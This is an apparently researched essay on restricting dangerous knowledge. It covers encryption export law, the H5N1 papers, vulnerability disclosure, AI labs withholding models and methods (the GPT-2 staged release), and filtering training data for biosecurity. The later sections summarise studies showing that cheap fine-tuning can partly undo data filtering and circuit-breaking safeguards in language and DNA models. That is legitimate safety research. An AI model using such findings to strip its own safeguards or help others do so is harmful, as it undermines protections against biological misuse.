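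By the late 1990s online shopping depended on strong encryption, foreign companies were selling it, and American companies were complaining about lost sales. In January 2000 the Commerce Department let companies export most encryption products after a review, and let programmers post publicly available source code if they notified the government. Broad controls on civilian encryption had lasted about a quarter of a century. Because of them, many web browsers sold abroad in the 1990s used deliberately weakened encryption. Many websites and browsers kept supporting the weak version after the controls were relaxed, and in 2015 researchers showed that attackers could trick modern software into using it.

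### What the First Amendment leaves open

The cryptography disputes also led to the main US rulings on whether the government can restrict the publication of code. Under the First Amendment, courts are most hostile to prior restraint, which means stopping publication in advance instead of punishing it afterwards.

Two of the three judges in Bernstein's case ruled for him. They reasoned that cryptographers use source code, the human-readable form of a program, to express ideas much as mathematicians use equations, so licensing source code meant licensing scientific expression. The government objected that code also controls a computer, but the two judges held that it was still protected as expression. They found the licensing scheme unconstitutional because officials had unlimited discretion, could refer applications to the President with no deadline, and faced no court review. The dissenting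 judge thought source code was mainly a tool, since most people who download an encryption program want to encrypt messages rather than read the code.

This case settled less than people often suggest when they cite it as establishing that code is speech. The majority said it was not treating all software as expressive, and it gave no opinion on object code, the ones and zeros that a machine runs. In September 1999 the Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the rehearing became moot after the rules changed.

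The Sixth Circuit's ruling in a similar case, *Junger v. Daley* (2000), still stands. The judges held that the First Amendment protects source code, but that national security can outweigh that protection if the government shows that the harm is real and that its rule would reduce it. They sent the case back without deciding whether the encryption rules met that test. In 2001, another appeals court, in New York, upheld a ban on distributing a program that unlocked DVDs, reasoning that the ban applied to what the program did.

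In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), the Third Circuit further narrowed the First Amendment's protection of code. New Jersey had made it a crime to give unlicensed residents the files for 3D-printing a gun. The judges held that code with no expressive purpose, use or intent falls outside the First Amendment, and that whoever claims protection must show that the restricted use communicates ideas. They reasoned that otherwise there might be a constitutional right to distribute ransomware. The plaintiffs lost because they hadn't explained what was expressive about their files.

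Defense Distributed and Second Amendment Foundation (2026) have since asked the Supreme Court whether the First Amendment covers communicative code without further evidence that the code is expressive. In September, the justices told New Jersey to respond (Edwards, 2026, *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case*).

None of these cases concerned model weights. Weights look more like object code than source code, because people don't read billions of numbers to learn an idea. The Third Circuit's test would help a government defend a ban on publishing weights, but a researcher who studies them to learn how models work could argue that they communicate something. The courts also haven't decided whether a licensing scheme with short deadlines and prompt review could lawfully cover dangerous code.

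The First Amendment limits only the government, so it doesn't prevent a company or journal from refusing to publish something. People can also agree by contract to limit their own freedom to publish. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court enforced a former CIA officer's promise to submit his writings for review, and let the government take the profits from a book he had published without submitting it.

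### The H5N1 papers

In 2011 two teams of virologists, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, found ways to make H5N1 bird flu viruses spread through the air between ferrets. H5N1 had killed more than half of the roughly 600 people with confirmed infections, but it rarely passed from person to person. The teams submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*. In December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the US government, recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but leave out the details needed to repeat the work.

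The board could only advise, but the journals held the papers while the government looked for a way to give the details to scientists who needed them. Nobody found a practical one. Deciding who qualified was hard, and the text would have leaked easily once hundreds of people had it. Fouchier had also described his main result at a conference in September, before the board gave its advice. In March 2012 the board reviewed revised manuscripts and reversed its advice, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. The members had clearer information about how dangerous the viruses were, and had heard that the mutations could help health officials recognise a threatening strain in the wild. Both papers were in print by the end of June.

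The Dutch government had more power than the American board. It told Fouchier that he needed an export licence to send his manuscript abroad. He applied under protest and received one. The restriction on the details had lasted about six months.

The flu researchers' own pause lasted longer. In January 2012 they agreed to stop this kind of experiment for 60 days, then extended the pause to about a year. From 2014 to 2017, the US government withheld new funding from some experiments that could make flu and related viruses more dangerous. A funder can act before there is a result to suppress, which avoids most of the difficulties the advisory board faced.

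### Computer security

In November 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a self-copying program that disrupted much of the early internet. Researchers at Berkeley recovered its code, and the US Department of Defense reportedly encouraged them not to publish it. The department's research agency, DARPA, then funded a centre, CERT, to coordinate the response to such attacks. CERT collected reports of software flaws, passed them privately to the manufacturers and warned the public once there was a fix.

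Many people who found software flaws came to dislike this arrangement, because a manufacturer with no deadline could leave its customers exposed for months. From 1993, some of them posted full details on a mailing list called Bugtraq, arguing that publicity made companies act. Shevlane and Dafoe cite the legal scholar Peter Swire, who explains that openness suits software better than minefields because outsiders who see the code can help repair it, while an army learns little from strangers who know where its mines are.

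Coordinated disclosure grew out of this dispute. The person who finds a flaw tells the manufacturer in private, gives it a fixed time to produce a patch, and then publishes. CERT adopted a 45-day limit in 2000, and Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, has normally allowed 90 days since 2014. The finder can publish even if there is no patch, which puts pressure on the manufacturer to produce one. The arrangement has survived without much help from the law because the manufacturer gets time, the finder gets credit, and the flaw has to stay secret for only a few weeks or months.

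Keeping secrets without a deadline for disclosure has worked less well in computer security. The US National Security Agency kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret for its own use, reportedly for years, until it lost control of the attack code. Microsoft issued a patch in March 2017, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the code in April. In May, the WannaCry attack used the code against computers whose owners hadn't installed the patch, including many in British hospitals.

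### Why some restrictions lasted

The cases differ most clearly in whether the knowledge was useful without something scarce. Publishing Morland's article did limited damage to the wider system of controls because readers still needed a nuclear industry to use it, whereas anyone with a computer could use Bernstein's code. For this reason, people who want lasting controls on AI tend to focus on controlling chips.

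Restricting knowledge was also easier when the authorities controlled the researchers before there was anything to publish. The Manhattan Project employed its scientists, though Klaus Fuchs still passed secrets to the Soviet Union. The US government tried to restrict the H5N1 papers and Morland's article only after the manuscripts were finished and several people had read them.

The two best voluntary arrangements, the physics committee of 1940 and coordinated disclosure, let researchers keep the credit for their work, whereas Szilard had asked Joliot-Curie to risk losing his. Civilian demand made restriction harder. Few businesses needed warhead designs, but by the 1990s banks and software companies had strong reasons to want good encryption everywhere.

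Governments helped decide what to publish in all four older fields, whereas AI laboratories at first made such decisions almost entirely on their own.

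## Withholding AI research: papers, code and trained models

After finishing a project, an AI laboratory can withhold the idea, the written method, the code or the trained model. Withholding some of these slows a competent imitator much more than withholding others.

The idea behind an AI advance is often just that something works, for example that a program trained only to predict the next word can also translate and answer questions. Withholding the idea can delay rivals the longest, because those who don't know it may spend years on something else. It is also the hardest secret to keep, because anyone who tries the finished product can see what it does.

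The method includes how large to make the model, which text to train it on, and which settings ruin a training run. A good team that knows the result is possible can find a working method by trial and error, so secrecy sets that team back by roughly the time and money it spends on failed experiments. For a small model that may be a few weeks of work, but for the largest ones it can cost millions of dollars.

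Withholding code usually slows a good team least, because the team can rewrite it from the paper. In 2019, Microsoft researchers worried that their chatbot, DialoGPT, gave offensive replies, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Substitutes were available online, and one of the researchers linked to them. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, draws the general lesson that no amount of how-to information is enough for the good uses but too little for the bad ones.

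A team that wants to reproduce a model but doesn't have the trained version has to pay for the data and computing power itself. An OpenAI employee told Shevlane that models like GPT-3, the company's 2020 language model, are "basically like compressed compute". The employee thought that AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, owed more to clever methods. If so, withholding the trained model does a lot to protect something like GPT-3, while a laboratory with something like AlphaFold has more reason to withhold the method.

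### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI's GPT-2 was the field's first real test of withholding AI research. Shevlane studied the episode in his thesis, using blog posts, social media and 42 interviews with members of the AI research community between 2019 and 2021.

GPT-2 continued whatever text a user gave it. Given two sentences about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, it invented a Dr Jorge Pérez of the University of La Paz who had found them. While developing it in 2018, some people at OpenAI wondered whether they had made "deep fakes for text", and one senior employee recalled advice not to release it before that November's American midterm elections. In January 2019 Google researchers listed writing long, realistic articles among the exciting uses of a similar design. OpenAI staff expected Google to publish in the ordinary way and wanted to frame the debate first. They also saw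 withholding the model as partly symbolic, a chance for the field to practise caution before it badly needed to.

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI published a paper on GPT-2 and released the smallest of the model's four versions, which has 124 million weights. It withheld the three larger versions, the training data and the training code. OpenAI's own account, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), lists the company's main worries as fake news, impersonation by email and automated abuse on social media. OpenAI planned to release the larger versions one at a time and watch for misuse between releases. It released the version with 355 million weights in May.

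Many researchers were unimpressed because GPT-2 used familiar methods at a larger scale. One critic joked that it must be dangerous because it had beaten the previous record on a standard test by 0.8 points. Calling a model newly dangerous also implies that it is new, so the warning sounded to some people like an attempt to claim credit.

In June, Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, announced that he had reproduced the largest version of GPT-2 and would publish it unless somebody changed his mind. He had spent about 200 hours on it and used computing power he valued at $43,000, which Google provided free. He thought the code OpenAI had released was about 80% of what he needed. Poor documentation could also be an obstacle. *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, an account of one reproduction, calls Google's documentation "a god damn Kafkaesque nightmare".

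OpenAI's head of policy talked to Leahy about Russian disinformation, but Leahy still leaned towards publishing his model. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute then argued that GPT-2 itself would probably do little harm, but that laboratories would one day need time to check far more dangerous systems, and it was worth getting used to such delays now. Leahy changed his mind at once and kept the model private. It turned out to be much less capable than GPT-2, so he had withheld less than people assumed at the time.

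OpenAI released the 774-million version on 20 August. Two days later, two master's students at Brown University published a model with 1.5 billion weights, the same size as the one OpenAI was still withholding. Neither student had any experience with language models, according to *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues. They adapted the code that the developers of Grover, the fake-news model, had published in May. OpenAI had said little in its paper about how it cleaned its data, so the students made their own rules for filtering web pages that Reddit users had linked to.

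The students estimated that one training run cost about $50,000. One of them told Shevlane that the whole project used about $500,000 worth of free computing power because they trained ten versions, though the first was the best. He thought a patient person could do it for under $10,000.

Salesforce published a slightly larger model in September. In November OpenAI released the last version of GPT-2. It said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse and conceded that motivated people could build such models without its help.

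### What the delay achieved

Shevlane counts the staged release as a partial success because a malicious user had to wait four to seven months to download something comparable. OpenAI also learned from research done in that time. Researchers at Cornell asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's writing out of 10. The three larger versions scored 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91, so the largest was barely more convincing than the next largest. A group at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda. Solaiman and colleagues monitored public forums and found people discussing misuse but nobody writing code for it, though they couldn't see what governments or skilled criminals were doing.

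The delay probably prevented little harm, because the large amounts of fake text that OpenAI feared didn't appear. But nobody knew in February that they wouldn't, and OpenAI delayed the release largely to find out.

Several companies respected OpenAI's schedule. Hugging Face held back its larger model, and so did the Israeli company AI21, even though it thought people were exaggerating the fake-news risk. NVIDIA published the code for a model with 8.3 billion weights but withheld the weights themselves. By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had reproduced GPT-2. But one willing group was enough to give the public a full-size copy, as the unilateralist's curse predicts. The Brown students who released it hadn't discussed their plans with OpenAI's policy team.

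Companies can withhold research more easily than universities, because they can review their employees' papers before publication and block them. They can also do this for reasons other than preventing harm. In 2020 Google's reviewers asked Timnit Gebru, who studied the ethics of AI, to hold off publishing a paper on the risks of large language models. Google said the paper fell short of its standards, but many outsiders suspected the company of suppressing criticism. Gebru left during the dispute and says Google fired her.

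OpenAI's strictness about access also encouraged the copying. It approved only four outside research groups. The Grover team and the Brown students had both wanted to study GPT-2 but couldn't get the access they needed, so they built their own models. Google supplied or helped with the computing for Grover, both student projects and the Salesforce model. One of the Brown students believed Google wanted to show that large models were easier to train on its chips than on NVIDIA's. He said Google had asked them to publish quietly.

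A staged release can also fail through carelessness or theft. In 2022 Stability AI put its image generator, Stable Diffusion, online before publishing the weights, and *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that the weights leaked 12 days later. Even a staged release that stays on schedule becomes less effective over time, because training gets cheaper. By May 2024 anyone could retrain the smallest GPT-2 in 90 minutes for $20 (Willison, 2024, *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20*). Two months later the programmer Andrej Karpathy, who wrote the code for that run, trained a full-size version for $672.

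### Ethics review at conferences

Many AI researchers send their papers to the same few conferences, so a conference could, in principle, control far more research than any one laboratory. In 2020 NeurIPS, the most prestigious of these conferences, began asking for a statement of each paper's broader impact on society and sent some papers to ethics reviewers.

This gave the conference very little control. NeurIPS accepted nearly 2,000 papers that year. Reviewers flagged 13 submissions for ethical review, and the conference rejected four on ethical grounds. Many authors complained that their work had no particular social consequences, and most of the statements were poor. The organisers weakened the requirement the following year.

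Shevlane thinks the main problem was that reviewers saw rejection as too harsh except in extreme cases, so they mostly asked authors to change the wording. Rejection wouldn't have kept much secret anyway, since authors often put their papers online before the conference has decided. Reviewers can also seldom point to the one paper that made a dangerous system possible, because the danger builds up over hundreds of papers that look harmless individually.

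Surveillance is an example of how this affected the reviewers' idea of risk. A large share of AI research could help someone build surveillance tools. The conference had no means of dealing with that, but it could search the accepted papers for the word "surveillance" and check how their authors had written about it.

Shevlane studied the cases of GPT-2, OpenAI's interface to GPT-3, and the conference reviews, and found that in all three, people started from what they could control and then looked for risks they could reduce that way. With GPT-2, OpenAI controlled when each version came out, and fake text was the one danger that depended on the timing. The model could also help a government sort through private messages, but Google's earlier BERT model did that about as well and was already public. So the discussion was about fake news, although some of the people involved were more worried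 about future systems that could threaten humanity.

This interpretation is based on interviews and can't prove what OpenAI or the conference would have worried about with better tools. It is reasonable to work on the risks one can do something about, but a mistake to assume that those risks are the biggest. Shevlane suggests that a cruder rule, such as delaying all of a laboratory's papers by a year, might look arbitrary but suit the danger better, because nobody would have to guess which paper mattered.

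### The dispute over the scaling papers

OpenAI guarded GPT-3's weights more closely than GPT-2's, but it published the research behind the model. In January 2020 an OpenAI team led by Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish reported how language models improve as they grow. Their measure was loss, which says how badly a model predicts the next token. If the developer divides the computing power sensibly between a larger model and more data, then

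loss ∝ (training compute)^(−0.05)

Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, a reduction of 11%. Such reductions are small but predictable, and in May the GPT-3 paper showed that they can bring new abilities. GPT-3 had more than 100 times as many weights as GPT-2 and could attempt many new tasks after seeing a few examples.

Some researchers thought the GPT-3 paper was riskier than the model. OpenAI could monitor how people used the model and cut off their access, but it couldn't control what readers did with the paper. The paper showed rich companies and governments that spending more on computing would reliably produce a more capable system, which made the investment less of a gamble. Within about a year and a half, Huawei, DeepMind, a South Korean company, and Microsoft and NVIDIA jointly had all announced very large language models.

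However, the idea was already public. The computer scientist Rich Sutton had argued in a widely read 2019 essay that general methods with more computing power work best in the long run. NVIDIA and Microsoft had announced models with 8.3 billion and 17 billion weights before the GPT-3 paper came out. OpenAI also wanted to sell access to GPT-3, and its customers would soon have seen what a very large model could do.

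The paper probably sped up a race that had already begun. Whether the paper or the model was riskier to release depends on whom one is worried about. A scaling law is useless to a scammer, who needs a working model, but valuable to a laboratory deciding whether to spend a hundred million dollars on its next model.

A correction to the 2020 paper shows how valuable a few lines of method can be. Kaplan's team had advised developers with ten times the compute to make the model about five times larger and use about twice the data. In 2022 DeepMind researchers found that both should grow about threefold. They tested this by training a model with 70 billion weights on 1.4 trillion tokens, which took about as much compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, with 280 billion weights and 300 billion tokens. The smaller model did better on nearly every test and cost less to run. Laboratories had been following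 the old advice for two years, and DeepMind could have kept its finding secret while its rivals continued to waste compute.

### What laboratories publish now

Leading American laboratories now publish much less about how they build their models. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, in March 2023, covered test results at length but left out the model's size, hardware, training compute, data and training method. OpenAI cited both competition and safety as reasons. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more pressing reason for the time being, and that the company had been wrong to share so much in the past.

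A major release today usually comes with a long document on the model's abilities, dangers and safeguards, but very little about how to build it. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, gave developers an average of 58 points out of 100 in 2024 and 40 in 2025. The researchers changed their criteria in between, so the size of the fall is uncertain. They found companies especially secretive about training data and compute.

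Laboratories also limit what their own staff can publish and discuss. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind was holding back some papers on generative AI for six months, and that OpenAI had let staff discuss one project in shared offices only with colleagues cleared for it. Californian courts generally won't enforce a contract that stops an employee from joining a competitor, so companies there rely on confidentiality agreements and trade-secret law. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing confidential files about the company's AI supercomputers while he was working with Chinese firms. The law can do much less about an engineer who copies no files but remembers which experiments failed.

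Several Chinese developers have instead disclosed a lot about how they built their models. DeepSeek's December 2024 report on its V3 model gave the number of weights (671 billion, of which 37 billion are active for any one token), the amount of training text (14.8 trillion tokens) and the computing time (about 2.8 million chip-hours). It also explained how using less precise arithmetic had saved computing power. It put the cost of the final training run at about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. But DeepSeek disclosed little about where the text came from and didn't publish the full training code, so an outsider could learn a lot from the report but couldn't repeat the work exactly.

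DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, explained this openness in a 2024 interview by saying that secrecy could hold off competitors only for a while, and that a company's lasting advantage was a team that kept learning. This view suits a company that is catching up, since it has fewer secrets to lose and more to gain from attention.

### How fast methods spread

Some evidence supports Liang's view. In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a model that works through a problem at length before it answers. The company said it had used reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and gets a reward for doing well, but it withheld the details and hid the model's full reasoning from users. On 20 January 2025, just over four months later, DeepSeek and another Chinese company, Moonshot, each published a model of this kind and described how they had trained it. Both had found that rewarding correct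 answers was enough to produce most of their models' reasoning ability.

Two teams publishing on the same day suggests that the method wasn't hard to find for people who knew it existed. But they might not have found it as quickly without OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI has also alleged that DeepSeek trained on outputs from OpenAI's models, so the discovery may not have been entirely independent.

Staff who change employers also take their knowledge of methods with them. Anthropic's founders, who left OpenAI around the end of 2020, included Kaplan and Tom Brown, the first author of the GPT-3 paper. By December 2021 the new company had trained a model with 52 billion weights. It is hard to say how much time the founders' experience saved, because they could have learned part of what they needed from published papers, but few other start-ups trained a similar model that year.

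AI may not be unusual in how quickly its secrets spread. A survey of 100 American firms, published by the economist Edwin Mansfield in 1985, reported that rivals generally learned the details of a new product or process within about a year. A laboratory that keeps its methods secret will probably have a lead of months, and perhaps a year or more in practical skills that nobody writes down.

### The case for publishing

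Openness lets other people check a claim. When OpenAI said that GPT-2 was unusually capable, outsiders could judge this only from its paper, some samples and the smallest version of the model. Researchers were annoyed to learn that journalists had tried the model before they could. One doctoral student told Shevlane that he doubted any claimed advance until he could test it himself. He also pointed out that by the time researchers have established that a public model is dangerous, it is too late to withdraw it.

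Openness also helps safety research, because far more capable researchers work outside any one laboratory than inside it, and they try things its staff wouldn't think of. In April 2019 a member of OpenAI's policy team warned a colleague that they had nowhere near enough research to make good decisions about GPT-2. The lead researcher on Grover, a model that writes fake news, thought that withholding such models was the biggest danger, because defenders would then have no way to respond when an adversary built one. His team had found that a model that writes fake news is also good at spotting it.

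Detection turned out to be harder than that suggests. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the text produced by the largest GPT-2 model. If 100 of 10,000 articles were machine-written and the detector also wrongly flagged 5% of the genuine ones, it would flag 95 fakes and 495 genuine articles, so only about one in six flagged articles would be machine-written. OpenAI estimated that a usable system would need to be at least 99.9% accurate. Access to the model helped researchers discover this problem but didn't give them a defence.

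Withholding research also affects who benefits from it, because a laboratory that publishes nothing decides alone which problems its models are used for. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) gives the example of languages with little written text. A model trained on many languages can carry over what it has learned from languages with more text, so if its weights are public, people can adapt it to a language that no company would find profitable.

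Some of these arguments don't require publishing everything. Checking a claim about safety requires access to the model and the test results, but usually not the details of how it was trained. Adapting a model to a neglected language requires the weights or something close to them. Much of what laboratories now withhold would mainly help their competitors, and its secrecy is a poor guide to how dangerous it is.

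*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* proposes that outsiders audit a model during a staged release, with a neutral board choosing who gets early access. If the laboratory chooses its own auditors, they may fear losing access if they report something embarrassing. A board could let outsiders test the model without showing rivals how to build it, but the laboratory would have to be willing to wait for the results, which can take months, while competitors release their own models.

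## Restricting training data

A model can answer questions about viruses because its developer trained it on material about viruses. A developer who wants a less dangerous model can therefore leave dangerous material out of the training data, which is called data filtering. This limits only that developer's model and doesn't make the material harder for others to get. Whoever holds a dangerous dataset can also keep it from people who might train on it, which limits every developer who can't get the dataset, including those who would never agree to filter their training data.

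Teaching a model to refuse leaves the dangerous knowledge in its weights, where further training can uncover it. A model trained on filtered data should lack that knowledge, so anyone who wants the missing ability has to teach it to the model, which takes computing power, some skill and the missing data. Access controls on datasets are meant to make that data hard to get.

### Leaving dangerous text out

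*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested filtering on language models with 6.9 billion weights. The team came mainly from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and the UK's AI Security Institute. They trained several models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on filtered data, using 550 billion tokens for each.

The filter had two stages. A program first searched every document for terms on a list that a language model had compiled from papers on risky biology. More than 90% of documents passed this stage. A small classifier then checked the rest to separate dangerous material from ordinary biology. The strictest version skipped the classifier and dropped every flagged document, about 8 to 9% of the total. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

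The team tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions about fairly harmless knowledge closely related to dangerous knowledge, but didn't test whether they could help make a weapon. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scores 46% on the original test, so the team dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone and added a version in which the model rates each answer separately. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension hardly changed.

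The researchers then tried to undo the filtering by fine-tuning the models on related scientific text. They report that the models substantially resisted this through 10,000 training steps and about 305 million tokens, more than ten times what earlier safeguards added after training had withstood. One such safeguard, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous topics. Even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking, but it did not give the filtered models the knowledge they lacked.

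This is still little protection in absolute terms. The 305 million tokens amount to about one part in 1,800 of the original training, and Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) put the computing cost of one such run at about $50 in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. O'Brien and colleagues concede that someone able to run a hundred steps could easily run thousands. They think good data may be harder to get than computing power. The WMDP datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material would take rarer expertise. But they admit that nobody yet understands how the effort spent on such a dataset relates to the damage it can do.

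Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information in the prompt. When the researchers gave filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models used it well, so a web search could supply what training left out. Adding circuit breaking helped, but no combination of defences held up when the researchers both fine-tuned a model and supplied the text. The researchers point out that a person who can find the passage doesn't need the model to repeat it. This is reassuring about single facts, but less so about a long project, where much of a model's help might come from combining many passages.

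Filtering appears to work better for some kinds of content than others. When other researchers removed toxic text from training data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to prompt into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts that appear in few documents, but fails for general tendencies such as rudeness, which a model can learn from almost any text.

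### Later tests, and what laboratories disclose

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filter individual tokens instead of whole documents. They tested models with up to 1.8 billion weights, and filtering reduced the unwanted ability more in the larger ones. They also argue that a developer could later train the missing material back in at reasonable cost, but that this would still be expensive for an adversary. Roland and colleagues (2026) confined the risky knowledge to a small part of the model, so that a developer could delete that part before release and keep a complete copy for trusted users. Their method also reduced the unwanted ability more in larger models, in tests on models with up to 5 billion weights.

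The large laboratories have disclosed much less about how they filter the training data for their own products. O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that several had mentioned filtering for harmful content, but none had said precisely what it removed, how much it removed, or how it checked the result. Anthropic researchers published a filtering experiment that August, which Maiwald and colleagues cite as evidence that filtering can weaken a model's abilities in a chosen subject while leaving its other abilities largely intact. Outsiders still can't judge from these disclosures how well the filtering for a commercial model works.

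*The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) argues that filtering training data can also be used to suppress information a government dislikes. When a model refuses to answer, the user at least knows there is something it won't discuss, but a model that never learned about a massacre may answer as if there were nothing to know. Publishing the filtering rules would make such abuse easier to spot, though a detailed list of dangerous documents would also help people looking for them.

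### The Evo 2 exclusion

Evo 2 is a model of DNA that anyone can download. In *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues (2026) describe training it on 9 trillion base pairs, the "letters" of DNA. They left out viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, such as animals, plants and fungi), then checked that the exclusion had worked. ScienceBlog reports that the model did no better than chance at certain tasks involving these viruses, and that attempts to make it generate dangerous viral proteins produced "effectively random" sequences.

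The exclusion left the model useful for other work. Gavi's *AI‑designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace* reports that researchers have used Evo 2 and other models to design viruses that attack *E. coli* bacteria. The exclusion was never meant to cover such viruses, which might one day treat infections that antibiotics can't.

Two teams have tested how well excluding viruses from the training data still limits a model after someone fine-tunes it on them. Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, fine-tuned Evo 2 on 110 viral genomes and tested it on 12 others. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options a model is choosing between, so a model guessing blindly among DNA's four letters would score 4. On the 12 test genomes, the original Evo 2 had a median score of 3.83 and the fine-tuned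 version 3.55. A control version, fine-tuned only on viruses that infect bacteria, scored 3.73, and the difference between the two fine-tuned versions wasn't statistically significant.

Black and colleagues also tested whether the models could identify mutations that help the COVID-19 virus escape antibodies, although none had been trained on that virus. Given one mutation that helps it escape and one that doesn't, the version fine-tuned on human viruses would rank the two correctly about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing and about 80% for EVEscape, a tool built for this task. Fine-tuning therefore partly reversed the effect of the exclusion, but the model remained weaker than a specialised tool. The test may understate what an attacker could do, because the team had to shorten the stretch of DNA the model processes at once and didn't test its ability to write new sequences.

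Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, found that the effect of fine-tuning depends on how closely the viruses are related. Fine-tuning on some species in a genus quickly improved the model's predictions for another species in the same genus. When the species belonged to different genera of the same family, the improvement was modest in one family and absent in another. Fine-tuning also raised the average correlation between predicted and measured effects of mutations from 0.034 to 0.164, which is still weak but close to that of a model trained without the exclusion. They also found signs that Evo 2 held more relevant knowledge before fine-tuning than its outputs showed.

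Nobody outside the Evo 2 team can compare the model with an identical one trained on unfiltered data, so Maiwald and colleagues trained their own pairs of protein models, with and without proteins from viruses. The models had between 8 million and 3 billion weights. Filtering weakened predictions about viral proteins at every size and barely changed predictions about others. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened with size, because the unfiltered models improved faster. Retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for most of the effect, while the ability to predict mutations in the influenza family hardly fell. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored nearly all the lost performance for less than $80, even in the largest model.

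These scores measure skill at prediction, and nobody has established how much a given score adds to the danger of an attack. But filtering is a weak safeguard for a public model when anyone can download the missing data for free.

### Tiered access to biological data

*Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science*, therefore proposes controls on the data. The idea came out of a 2025 meeting for the 50th anniversary of the Asilomar conference, where biologists had agreed on safety rules for genetic engineering. More than 100 researchers endorsed controls on data to keep AI from helping to make biological weapons.

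A companion paper, *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026), sorts data into five Biosecurity Data Levels according to what a model could learn from them.

| Level | What the data would teach a model | Who could use them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not listed below, which covers the vast majority of biological data | Anyone |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes | Registered users, with logs and download limits |
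| 2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics jump between species, survive outdoors or evade detection | Users who have proved their identity |
| 3 | What makes human viruses spread, cause disease, or resist immunity and treatment | Users with approval for a particular project |
| 4 | Which changes make potential pandemic viruses worse than the known natural strains | Users who have passed advance screening |

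Level 1 includes the kind of data that Evo 2's developers left out. At levels 3 and 4, researchers would work in a trusted research environment, a secure computer system where they run their code on the data without taking the data away. Staff check any results before they leave the system, and a model trained on the most hazardous data might have to stay inside. Health researchers in England already analyse patient records this way through OpenSAFELY, but training a large model would need far more computing power. Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to pay for a shared system so that small laboratories can comply.

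An independent Pathogen Data Board, with experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics, would write the rules. The scientist in charge of a project would classify its data before collecting any, and a local or regional committee would review the decision by a fixed deadline. The Board would handle the most worrying experiments itself, and scientists could appeal to an independent body. The rules would bind private companies as well as government-funded laboratories. The scheme would settle in advance who qualifies to see restricted details, which nobody had done before the H5N1 dispute. Its deadlines and appeals would also avoid some of the faults that the judges found in the encryption rules in Bernstein's case.

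A great deal of data would stay open, because the controls would apply only to new data and the government would lift them for any pathogen causing a serious outbreak. Jassi Pannu, a co-author of both papers, told Axios in *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) that legitimate researchers should have access to such data but that nobody should post them for anonymous download. She also said that developers have no expert guidance on which data are risky and must guess what to exclude.

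### Public data, defenders and general skill

The strongest argument against these controls is that much of the data is already public. The proposal wouldn't recall any of it, and Maiwald and colleagues' fine-tuning was so cheap partly because their data was free. The case for controls rests on measurements that laboratories haven't made yet, such as how each possible mutation changes a virus's ability to spread. Such experiments take money and skill, so a new dataset may have only one or two holders at first. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that these measurements matter most, but acknowledge that some models already predict viral fitness from genetic sequences alone. If those models keep improving, restricting data at the upper levels will provide less protection.

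Controls also have to cover enough related viruses. When Maiwald and colleagues filtered out only some viral families, performance fell mainly for those families, which suggests that data on other families are a poor substitute. But results from Wei and colleagues suggest that data on a close relative can be a good substitute, so a rule that restricted one notorious virus and left the rest of its genus open would achieve little. Jaime Yassif of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that also works on biological threats, says it is an open question how broad the controls need to be.

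A barrier can be useful even if it only delays people. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* says that filtering slows or deters adversaries without blocking them, and that retraining a model has historically taken time and skill. That protection will shrink as AI agents learn to do the technical work, but agents still won't be able to download datasets that haven't been posted.

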